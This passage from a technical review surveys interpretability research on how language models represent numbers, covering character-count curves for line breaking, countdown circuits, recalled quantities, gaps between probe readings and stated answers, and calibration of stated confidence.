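They also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. At "called", for example, two features were active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The relative strength of two overlapping features gives a position between them, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same information. The ranges get wider as the count rises, similar to how the internal number line compresses large numbers.

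Probes on these early layers had a typical error of 5 characters. That is too coarse to decide reliably whether a 10-character word fits in a space of 8 characters, but the representation becomes more precise in later layers.

Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. Replacing the part of the state that represented a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model ended the line.

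### Measuring the distance to the end

The newline tokens carry the lengths of the earlier lines, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the current count with these lengths. When they compute the query at the current token and the key at the newline, they rotate one curve relative to the other, so each count best matches a slightly larger line length.

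A single circle gives a simplified version of this. If each character turns the circle by 1.8° and the head adds an offset of 8 characters, the match is

match = cos(1.8° × (count + 8 − line length))

The match reaches its maximum, cos 0° = 1, when the count is 42 and the line length is 50. It is also 1 when the count is 92 and the line length is 100, so the same head works for lines of any length.

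A single boundary head can't measure how many characters remain, because its response falls off on both sides of its peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Other heads have different offsets and distinguish these cases. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve on which each number of remaining characters has its own position.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, these two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from the words that don't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct arranges two numbers similarly when it compares them. On real text, the boundary predicted whether a newline came next with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the right word.

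Gurnee and colleagues used this account to make the model err. The symbols "@@" mark positions in files that record changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to them there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model's newline prediction broke down. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code.

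### Why a curve works better than a line

A straight number line has two disadvantages for this task, one of which affects the comparison between count and line length. If the count and the line length were each a single coordinate, the attention head could only multiply them. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 on a 50-character line and 2,520 on a 60-character line, even though the end of the longer line is further away. The match between two points on a circle can peak at a chosen difference, but the product of two positive numbers keeps growing as either number increases.

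The other disadvantage is a lack of room. Transformers rescale hidden states as they go, so a model can't keep counts apart just by making the states for large counts ever longer. Suppose no state can be longer than 1 and the model has to fit in 150 counts:

| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 0.042 |
| Three circles that turn once, twice and three times | 0.090 |

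With the same limit on length, the three circles keep neighbours almost seven times as far apart as the line does. (In this toy example, 1 and 150 also end up next to each other, which doesn't happen on an open curve like Haiku's.) The drawback is that some distant counts look slightly alike, because a curve packed into a few dimensions has to bend back towards itself. Gurnee and colleagues see this pattern in Haiku, and argue that it does little harm because attention strongly favours the best match.

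### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in five families of open models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters. For some of these models, the table shows how often they predicted line breaks correctly, the layer where a linear probe best read the character count, the probe's R² at that layer, and the share of variance in the average states that the first three principal components captured.

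| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | R² | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |

The average states again form a smooth curve in order of count. Unlike in Haiku, the count is clearest in later layers, never in the first two, and most of the curve lies in three dimensions instead of six. The count is also less precise. If the counts are spread evenly, an R² of 0.79 to 0.87 means a typical error of 16 to 20 characters, compared with about 5 in Haiku.

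GPT-2 had a much weaker version of the curve, and even the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more than size here. The count was as readable in Pythia 160M as in Pythia 410M, but Pythia 160M predicted line breaks much less accurately, so a readable count isn't enough for good predictions either.

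T-Tech also reports that the curve makes one turn about every 155 positions in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. That figure probably reflects the experiment more than the models, because all the lines were about 150 characters long and PCA tends to turn any smooth curve into waves that span the range of the data.

T-Tech's probes don't show that the open models use the curve, but Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does. Removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones had little effect.

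They then trained the model to bring its states closer to an ideal helix, without using correct line breaks as targets, much as they had done with circles for the calendar months. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on correct line breaks lowered the error more, to 4.6, but hardly changed the helix. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the relevant part of the states before training, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the helix. Copying the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9.

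Llama's mistakes probably come more from a poor estimate of the limit than from an imprecise count. When the original model had seen only one to three earlier lines, its error was 32.9 characters, and ordinary training cut this to 6.8. Having few earlier lines makes the limit harder to infer but doesn't make the current line harder to count.

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026) describes how the curve develops in a small transformer trained only to break lines at one fixed width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, just as the model began to break lines accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed. This timing supports the idea that the model learns the curve because it helps with the task, though this model saw only one line width and so never had to infer the limit.

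### Counting down to other targets

Models also need to track how much text is left when they write to a set length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always wrote the requested number of words when that number was 10 or fewer.

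The model stores the target length at the token "-word". When the researchers copied the state there from a prompt with a shorter target, the model became ready to write the final word at the shorter length. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, where three attention heads read the target. These heads compare the current position with the target by matching two aligned curves, as Haiku's boundary heads do. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its end.

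The target can also come from a pattern in the text. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. They then replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from shorter strings. The model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length, although the text hadn't changed. In ordinary text, the heads' output also had the countdown pattern near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, but the researchers didn't intervene in those cases.

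In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to estimate how many tokens a model would write before its response ended. When the model wrote "Wait", which often signals that it will revise its reasoning, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's states along the probe's direction made its answers to school mathematics problems longer or shorter.

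Newer models keep running counts of items too. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items in a list with states from another list, then let the model continue counting. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Venkatesh (2026) found in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that a model counting repeated words can have the correct count internally and still give a wrong answer.

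### Sizes recalled from training

A model asked for a town's population has to get from a name to a quantity. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, provided early evidence of how this works in models that are now several generations old, mainly Llama 2 7B and 13B. They asked the models about 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation. They then used partial least squares to predict the model's answer, correct or not, from the hidden state at the end of the name. For Llama 2 13B, R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation (0.43).

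They then pushed the states along the directions they had found. The table shows Llama 2 13B's answers about the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, and the German town of Zittau. It gives the size of each push relative to the largest one they used.

| Push | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
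| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers move the right way, but in jumps. 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion are familiar as the populations of China and the world, so the push seems to make the model output a larger well-known number instead of scaling up the town's population. The birth years come from the smoothest of six directions. Along the one that best predicted birth years, one negative push gave 1619 and a stronger one gave 1888. Averaged over 100 people or places, the rank correlation between push and answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population.

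Word co-occurrence alone partly predicts such values, so it is not very surprising that probes can read them from hidden states. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated a well-known probing experiment with fixed word embeddings, which reflect only which words appear near each other in text. Averaging the embeddings for the words in a name was enough to predict historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Embeddings for whole Wikipedia entries did as well as Llama 2 7B. A name that often appears near "telegraph" probably belongs to someone from the nineteenth century, so a probe can estimate a date even if the model has no separate code for dates. The same caution applies to other remembered quantities, such as the economic statistics that researchers have since read from hidden states. Heinzerling and Inui's interventions are stronger evidence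 than their probes because the interventions changed the number the model stated.

### Known values and shortcuts

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether models that can recall two quantities, such as the lengths of two rivers, can also say which is larger. They asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion weights for the values of individual rivers, cities, mountains and so on, and separately asked the models to compare pairs of them. In general, ranking each pair by the model's own stated values gave more correct answers than asking the model to compare them directly.

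The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. For the values, the researchers used each model's most confident answer to three versions of the question, and if an answer contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. For the comparisons, they averaged the score over twelve versions, some of which asked for the smaller item, and the models found those harder. But the models' mistakes followed clear patterns, which these differences in scoring can't easily explain.

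To separate these patterns from real knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which each possible shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half of the time. They then divided the accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by the accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one:

- The order of the two names mattered most. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as accurate when the larger item was in the position it favoured.
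- Popularity, measured by page views, had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25. Models tended to pick the more famous item as the larger one.
- Association with words such as "longest" had a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.15.
- The model's own stated values had a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models, and less in smaller ones.

For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these three shortcuts predicted the choice better than the model's own values did. The 32-billion-weight models followed their values more often when the two values were far apart and when they were accurate. This strategy seems sensible, because a rough estimate is enough to compare two very different rivers but not two similar ones. It also explains why Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B stated more accurate values than some larger models but did worse at comparing them.

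Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their answers still contradicted their own numerical values in some cases, and the written reasoning sometimes seemed to reach an answer before any numbers appeared in it.

The study looked only at outputs, so it can't show what happens inside a model that takes a shortcut. The model might recall both lengths and fail to use them, or it might never recall them because the answer is only a name. El-Shangiti and colleagues could read birth years from hidden states during comparisons, so the first explanation is possible for at least some questions. Running their probes on the comparisons that Lehmann and colleagues' models got wrong would help settle which explanation is right.

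### Do these quantities share a code with numerals?

The character-count curve resembles the helix for written numbers, but the model may use different directions for each. Models represent many ordered things, including months and years, as curves of this kind. To show that a model represents two quantities the same way, researchers need to transfer a value from one to the other and get the right result.

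The closest test so far for running counts comes from Dunefsky and colleagues. They compared the keys that the countdown heads read at "-word", where a numeral sets the target, with the keys at the ends of DNA sequences and random strings, where the model has to infer it. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the most similar key in the other kind. The matching lengths were almost proportional, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97, so the model seems to convert written and inferred targets into a common form. But the researchers only compared the keys and didn't copy a target from one kind of prompt into the other. They also read the keys after the model had turned "10" into a sentence length, so the common form may be a code for lengths rather than the code the model uses to add 10 to another number.

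Heinzerling and Inui studied remembered sizes in Llama 2 by pushing the model's activations along the direction for one property. In the 7B model, this changed answers about other properties almost as consistently as answers about the intended one (average correlations of 0.53 and 0.65, respectively). The gap was wider in the 13B model (0.58 and 0.85). They suggest that the smaller model relies largely on a general scale from small to large, while the larger one adds directions for specific properties. Some of the effects on other properties may reflect facts about the world, since people born later also tend to die later. The experiment didn't include written numerals. AlQuabeh and colleagues studied birth years and populations, but they measured how the values are spaced and didn't test whether those values share directions with numerals.

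The best evidence for a shared code comes from calendar arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, and Feucht and colleagues could move sums between month questions and plain additions. But a month's position is a small whole number that people often write as a numeral, so the result may not extend to quantities such as the length of the Danube. A direct test would copy the magnitude from the hidden state for a written population, such as 40,000, into the state for a town's name, and check whether the model then outputs that population for the town.

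## When the internal value and the stated answer disagree

A probe sometimes recovers one number from a model's hidden states while the model writes another. Llama 3.1 8B often has the right sum internally when it names the wrong month. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of carrying is a different problem, because the model got the number right and only misdescribed its method.

A model's internal value and its stated answer can disagree for several reasons, so the phrase researchers often use for such results, that models "know more than they say", describes some cases better than others.

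### Four causes

Suppose a model is asked "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and writes 5.7 × 10², while a probe on its hidden states picks 580. The table gives four possible explanations and a test for each.

| Cause | What happened in the example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Present but not used | The state favours 580, but a habit of naming the first option decides the answer | Correct for the habit and see whether the answers improve |
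| Overwritten | An early layer favours 580, and a later one replaces it | Remove the later component and see whether 580 returns |
| Too late | The comparison is finished only after the layers that could have used it | Copy the late state into an earlier layer |
| Assembled by the probe | The state holds the two sizes, and only the probe compares them | Run the same probe on an untrained model, or change the state and watch the answer |

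More than one of these can be true of the same model. The probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

### Two notations, one comparison

The example comes from Yuchi and colleagues, who wrote 11,200 questions that each compare a plain numeral with one in scientific notation. When both numerals were in the same notation, the seven small open models they tested made no mistakes.

For Mistral 7B, the magnitude probe had a median error of 2.3% on these template questions, against 19.06% on scientific papers. That precision doesn't carry over from one notation to the other. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the probe's readings was no better than guessing which was larger.

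So they trained another probe to predict directly which number is larger, using the hidden state at the end of the question. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' own answers, first with one worked example in the prompt and then after fine-tuning (further training) on the task.

| Model | Probe | Answer, one example | Answer, fine-tuned | Answer, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
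| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

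GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, so the large gap between probe and answer may be specific to small models.

The probe had an advantage over the one-example answer because it learned from 8,000 labelled questions. Fine-tuning the models on the same questions closed most of the gap. On average, the probe beats the one-example answer by 39 points but the fine-tuned answer by only 5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned answer is better than the probe. Yuchi and colleagues defend the one-example test on the grounds that such basic questions should need few examples. That is a fair standard for numeracy, but much of the gap is then due to how little practice the models had with the task. However, fine-tuning changes a model, so it may have created part of the ability to compare quantities rather than revealed it.

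The method in the last column adds the probe's error to the fine-tuning loss, which pushes the model to represent the comparison in a form that is easier to read internally. The paper's results show that this raised average accuracy by 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, although its abstract describes the gain as being over the base models. About half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The result fits that conclusion, but the extra term also gives the model the correct answer to each training question a second time, which might help on its own.

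### What the probe can work out by itself

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, asked Pythia-6.9B questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", using numbers from 2 to 99, and trained a linear probe to tell which number was greater. The probe was right every time, while the model preferred the correct number only 63% of the time. This kind of result needs a control, so they also trained the same kind of probe on the model with its initial random weights, and that probe was already right 86% of the time.

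A random network hasn't learned that 84 is more than 64. But its hidden states still depend on its input tokens, so the probe can use the labels to learn a score for each token, much as someone could rank teams from match results without seeing them play. He et al. used no pair of numbers in both the training and test questions, but individual numbers appeared in both. They conclude that their numerical results don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

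The numbers in the notation study were too varied for a probe to learn one by one, but a probe may have been able to do well by comparing only first digits. Both numbers in a pair seem to have had the same number of digits before Yuchi and colleagues rewrote one of them. If so, and if all first digits were equally common, this shortcut would be right about 94% of the time. That would be enough to explain OLMo 2's probe score of 93.5%, but not Qwen3 8B's 98.9%. The paper doesn't report a control with an untrained model.

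Even when a model has learned both magnitudes, a linear probe can do the comparing. Suppose the weights *w*₁ recover the logarithm of the first number from the state *h*, and *w*₂ recover that of the second. Then

(*w*₁ − *w*₂)·*h* = log *a* − log *b*

and the sign of the result shows which number is larger. For 5.7 × 10² and 580, the base-2 logarithms are 9.155 and 9.180, so the probe returns −0.025 and picks 580. Training will find the combined weights *w*₁ − *w*₂ whether or not any part of the model ever subtracts one magnitude from the other. A probe for a sum has the same problem, since adding two sets of weights is just as easy.

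In four of the seven models Yuchi and colleagues tested, a probe trained to pick the larger number handled close pairs much better than a probe trained to predict the difference in logarithms. They take this as a sign that those four models really do compare the numbers. That is a reasonable guess, but we would expect a probe that only has to find the boundary between two answers to do better near that boundary anyway. Interventions would settle the question. Hindupur and colleagues intervened on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two-digit numbers and found a direction that carries the result of the comparison, but no one seems to have done the same for mixed notation.

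*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a failure to combine numbers in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which processed meaningless filler tokens instead of writing out their reasoning. One task was to recall two numbers and add them. When a model gave the wrong answer, both numbers could usually still be recovered from its hidden states, but the sum was almost entirely absent. The sum appeared among the most likely numbers 10 to 16 times as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. A linear probe trained on the sum might still have found it by adding the two numbers itself, which could have led a researcher to report that the model had computed the total.

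Štefánik and colleagues also found that the internal value is not always correct. In Llama 3.2 3B, their probe recovered the correct result of a calculation more often when the model went on to answer correctly than when it didn't.

### Habits that decide the answer

Some models in the notation study gave answers that barely depended on the numbers. Llama 2 7B always chose whichever position, first or second, held the right answer in the worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, it switched to the other position. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a weaker form of this pattern.

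Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the fault behind such a disagreement may be small. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument that were not in its training data.

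The obvious conclusion is that the model hides what it knows, but the information was nearly all in its output too. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", called the margin, was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.89). It was just always positive, so "yes" always won:

answer = yes if score(yes) − score(no) > 0

Raising the margin threshold above 0 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by moving the margins back to around zero. So researchers may be able to recover the missing information from the scores alone, without access to hidden states. Villuri and colleagues suggest checking the margin before concluding that a probe has found hidden information. They found nothing to recover on a task that involved tracking a long path across a grid, where the margin and the probe were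 both close to chance.

These were mostly questions of logic, but the same explanation may apply to part of the notation gap. With up to five worked examples that alternated the position of the right answer, Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 lost their preference for one position, and all the models improved. But this preference can't explain all the mistakes, because the small models still did no better than chance on numbers within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of those right. Yuchi and colleagues didn't report the scores behind the answers, so it isn't clear how many of the mistakes a different threshold would fix.

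They suspect that timing matters too. Accurate magnitudes appear only after several layers, and the comparison appears later still. Few layers may then be left to turn the comparison into an answer. They found that models whose first three layers gave better probe scores also gave better answers, but this is a correlation across only seven models, and a generally better model would probably do well on both. Copying the late comparison into an earlier layer would test the idea directly.

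### Counting the same word ten times

The best-known claim that a model overwrites a correct value comes from Venkatesh's study of repeated words, which first appeared in May 2026. Venkatesh asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

Linear probes could still recover the count from almost every layer of the models that failed, with an R² above 0.99 in most layers of Llama 3.2 1B. To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to see which answer ranks highest at that point. In each failing model, an MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the network changed the top-ranked number to the wrong one.

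Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count. The evidence supports the overwriting, but it doesn't establish that the overwritten value was a correct count. In Llama 3.2 1B, the favoured number before the MLP in layer 14 was 12 when the correct count was 10, so the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another. In Llama 3.2 3B, the favoured number was 10, but it was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it may not have been a count.

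Removing the MLP's output is a better test. In Llama 3.2 1B, this never produced a correct answer, and it changed a correct 8 to a 7. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the output with its average from lists of different words. The model then got three of six list lengths right, but it answered 11 for ten apples. The MLP clearly affects the answer, but removing its output doesn't reveal an intact count.

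The probes are also less informative than their scores suggest. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and every extra word made the prompt one token longer. A probe that detected only prompt length would have done just as well. The layer analysis used one prompt per condition, and small changes to the prompt could change the model's answer. Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly when the words had commas between them or when the question began with "how many".

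### Counts in larger models

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence, in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, that a model can represent the correct count internally even when it states a wrong one. They tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion weights, all released in 2024 or early 2025, on lists of 3 to 15 different items. Qwen2.5 32B was right every time for lists of ten common words, but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12.

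When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe recovered the true count from their states 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained to predict the number the model wrote was right only 40% to 76% of the time on the same states. So just before these models answered, the true count was easier to read from their states than the number they were about to give.

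Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of up to 10 items and tested it on longer ones. On the longer lists, it never gave the right count, and its estimates levelled off at about 10. Longer lists of common words also take more tokens, so this probe too may partly measure the length of the prompt.

They also tried to correct the answers by reversing the output of a late MLP and halving its strength. This fixed 20% to 25% of the mistakes on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. In a broader test in Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Asking the model to list the items before giving the total worked far better and raised accuracy to at least 97% in all three models they tried it on. A model can count the items as it writes them out, so this doesn't show that it represented the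 total beforehand.

Other researchers have located the fault elsewhere. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that, in models that count the letters in a word no better than chance, the last two MLPs lower the score of the correct count. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that models represent the count along directions that don't line up with those the output step uses for digits. Retraining only the output weights for the digits greatly improved accuracy when the model had to choose a digit, but didn't help when it wrote freely.

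*RepProbe* (2026) tests whether Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, which take video as input, can count repeated actions. On synthetic clips with few repetitions, a linear probe came within one of the true count more than 92% of the time, while the models' answers did so less than 59% of the time. A common argument for taking probes seriously, which the paper also makes, is that a model's output step is linear too, so any count the probe can read is also available to the output step. The output step could use that count if it had different weights, but its actual weights have to serve every kind of text, while the probe learned its weights from 1,000 labelled clips. Garcia's retrained digit weights are in effect a probe built into the model, and even they didn't fix the problem in ordinary writing.

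### Economic statistics

A model can work out counts and comparisons from the prompt, but it has to recall or estimate other numbers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill of the Bank of England studied these other numbers in *Revealing economic facts* (2025). They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number it wrote with the prediction of a linear model trained on Llama's hidden states. The table shows the rank correlation of each with the true values for US counties.

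| Statistic | Linear model on hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per person | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The written answers did best on statistics that people often publish and discuss. Llama gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, and a linear estimate can't match a memorised figure. For regions of the EU, though, the linear model did better even on population, by 0.77 to 0.72. For rarer statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values and the linear model did much better.

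The linear model needed true values to learn from, but 50 labelled places or companies were enough for it to beat Llama's written answers on nearly all the statistics in the study. Because a rank correlation ignores units and scale, the labels can't have helped just by showing what a typical value looks like. More likely, the linear model learned from them which traits of a place go with the statistic. The hidden state for a county may reflect that it is rural, poor and in the South, and 50 examples could be enough to learn how such traits relate to overdue mortgages. The linear model could then make a good estimate even if Llama had never encoded an overdue rate for any county.

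One of Buckmann and colleagues' tests supports this interpretation. If Llama stored each statistic as a ready-made value in the same format, a model trained to extract the other statistics should be able to extract that one too. When they tried this, the estimates were usually less accurate than Llama's written answers.

Another test suggests that Llama does encode somewhat more information than its written answers show. This time, the training data also included Llama's written answers for the target statistic, but still none of the true values. The resulting estimates beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from noise in the written answers, which training on many answers at once can average out.

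Giving the language model more help made less difference. Prompts with five examples did no better on average than the unfinished sentence. QwQ-32B, which reasons in writing, typically used 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its base model, but wasn't consistently more accurate. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have memorised more of the rarer figures or reason about them better.

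### Parts of an answer

A probe may also recover parts of an answer that the model never combined. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models that take images as input a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour and type. They asked each model to choose a set of items that stayed within a budget and met several other conditions. Gemma 3 27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but when it had to choose from eight cards, it picked a valid set only 19.75% of the time.

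To see whether smaller Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models represented the solution internally, Dai and colleagues trained a separate probe for each card to predict whether it belonged to the one valid set. With eight cards, the average AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73. The models' internal states therefore carry some information about the solution, but the probes are far from recovering the whole set. Even if eight independent predictions were each right 80% of the time, all eight would be right only 17% of the time. A probe could also do fairly well from its card's cost and weight alone, since a cheap, light item is more likely to fit the budget.

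Dai and colleagues also changed an item outside the solution so that it looked tempting, and kept the cases where this made the model fail. Restoring the hidden states from the original puzzle often repaired the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, this worked 96% of the time at the first layer and 88% of the time at block 24, but only 3% of the time at block 27. However, replacing every state in the prompt at the first layer amounts to giving the model the original puzzle, so a repaired answer there doesn't mean that the solution was already present. Dai and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models had solved the puzzles they got wrong.

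## Stated probabilities and internal confidence

Models also express their own uncertainty in numbers. A model asked where a court hearing will take place might answer "Westminster Magistrates' Court" with 90% confidence. A single outcome can't show whether the 90% was accurate, because even a good forecaster should be wrong on about one in ten such forecasts. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, and some have asked whether the hidden states contain a more accurate probability than the one the model writes.

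### Scoring ten forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the forecasts it makes with 70% confidence turn out right, and likewise for every other level. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts. It states 90% for five of them, of which three turn out right, and 60% for the other five, of which two turn out right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

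ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of forecasts) × |share right − average stated probability|

Each group contains half of the forecasts, and the gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.25.

The AUROC depends only on how often right forecasts have higher probabilities than wrong ones, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong forecasts make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong forecast. The right forecast has the higher probability in 9 pairs and the same probability in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60. A third measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and order. The table compares four ways of assigning probabilities to the same ten forecasts.

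| Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one group, 60% for the other | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.305 |
| 60% and 40% for the same groups | 0 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 90% for the right ones, 80% for the wrong ones | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.325 |

Rescaling the probabilities in the second row removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The forecasts in the third row are perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities don't indicate which ones to trust. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes ECE because it can give an uninformative forecaster the same score as a discerning one.

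### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose a model answers "2" to a multiple-choice question and states a 90% probability that the answer is right. Before answering, it may have given the token "2" a probability of 0.7, calculated from the same scores used to select the answer. A probe trained on the model's hidden states for many right and wrong answers might estimate a 55% chance that this one is right. Token probabilities are harder to use for free-form answers because different wordings of the same answer, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", split its probability.

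A model's stated probability often disagrees with its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Across individual questions on eight classification tasks, the average correlation was only 0.135. Instruction-tuned models stated higher probabilities than base models and had a higher expected calibration error (0.287 against 0.191). Stated probabilities also tended to cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for them to vary with internal confidence.

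In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break after the answer with one from a question on which the model had been less confident. The rating fell, although the question and answer were the same. The effect peaked at layer 26, while interventions at the token just before the rating worked only in later layers. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the state there can't depend on the request. Gemma therefore seems to judge its answer without being asked, and to retrieve that judgement later when it states its confidence.

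### A forecasting model and its probe

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared stated probabilities with probes in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. Each prompt contains a question about an event, usually with several news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability. In one set of runs, its answers were right about 37% of the time, but the probability it stated averaged about 50%.

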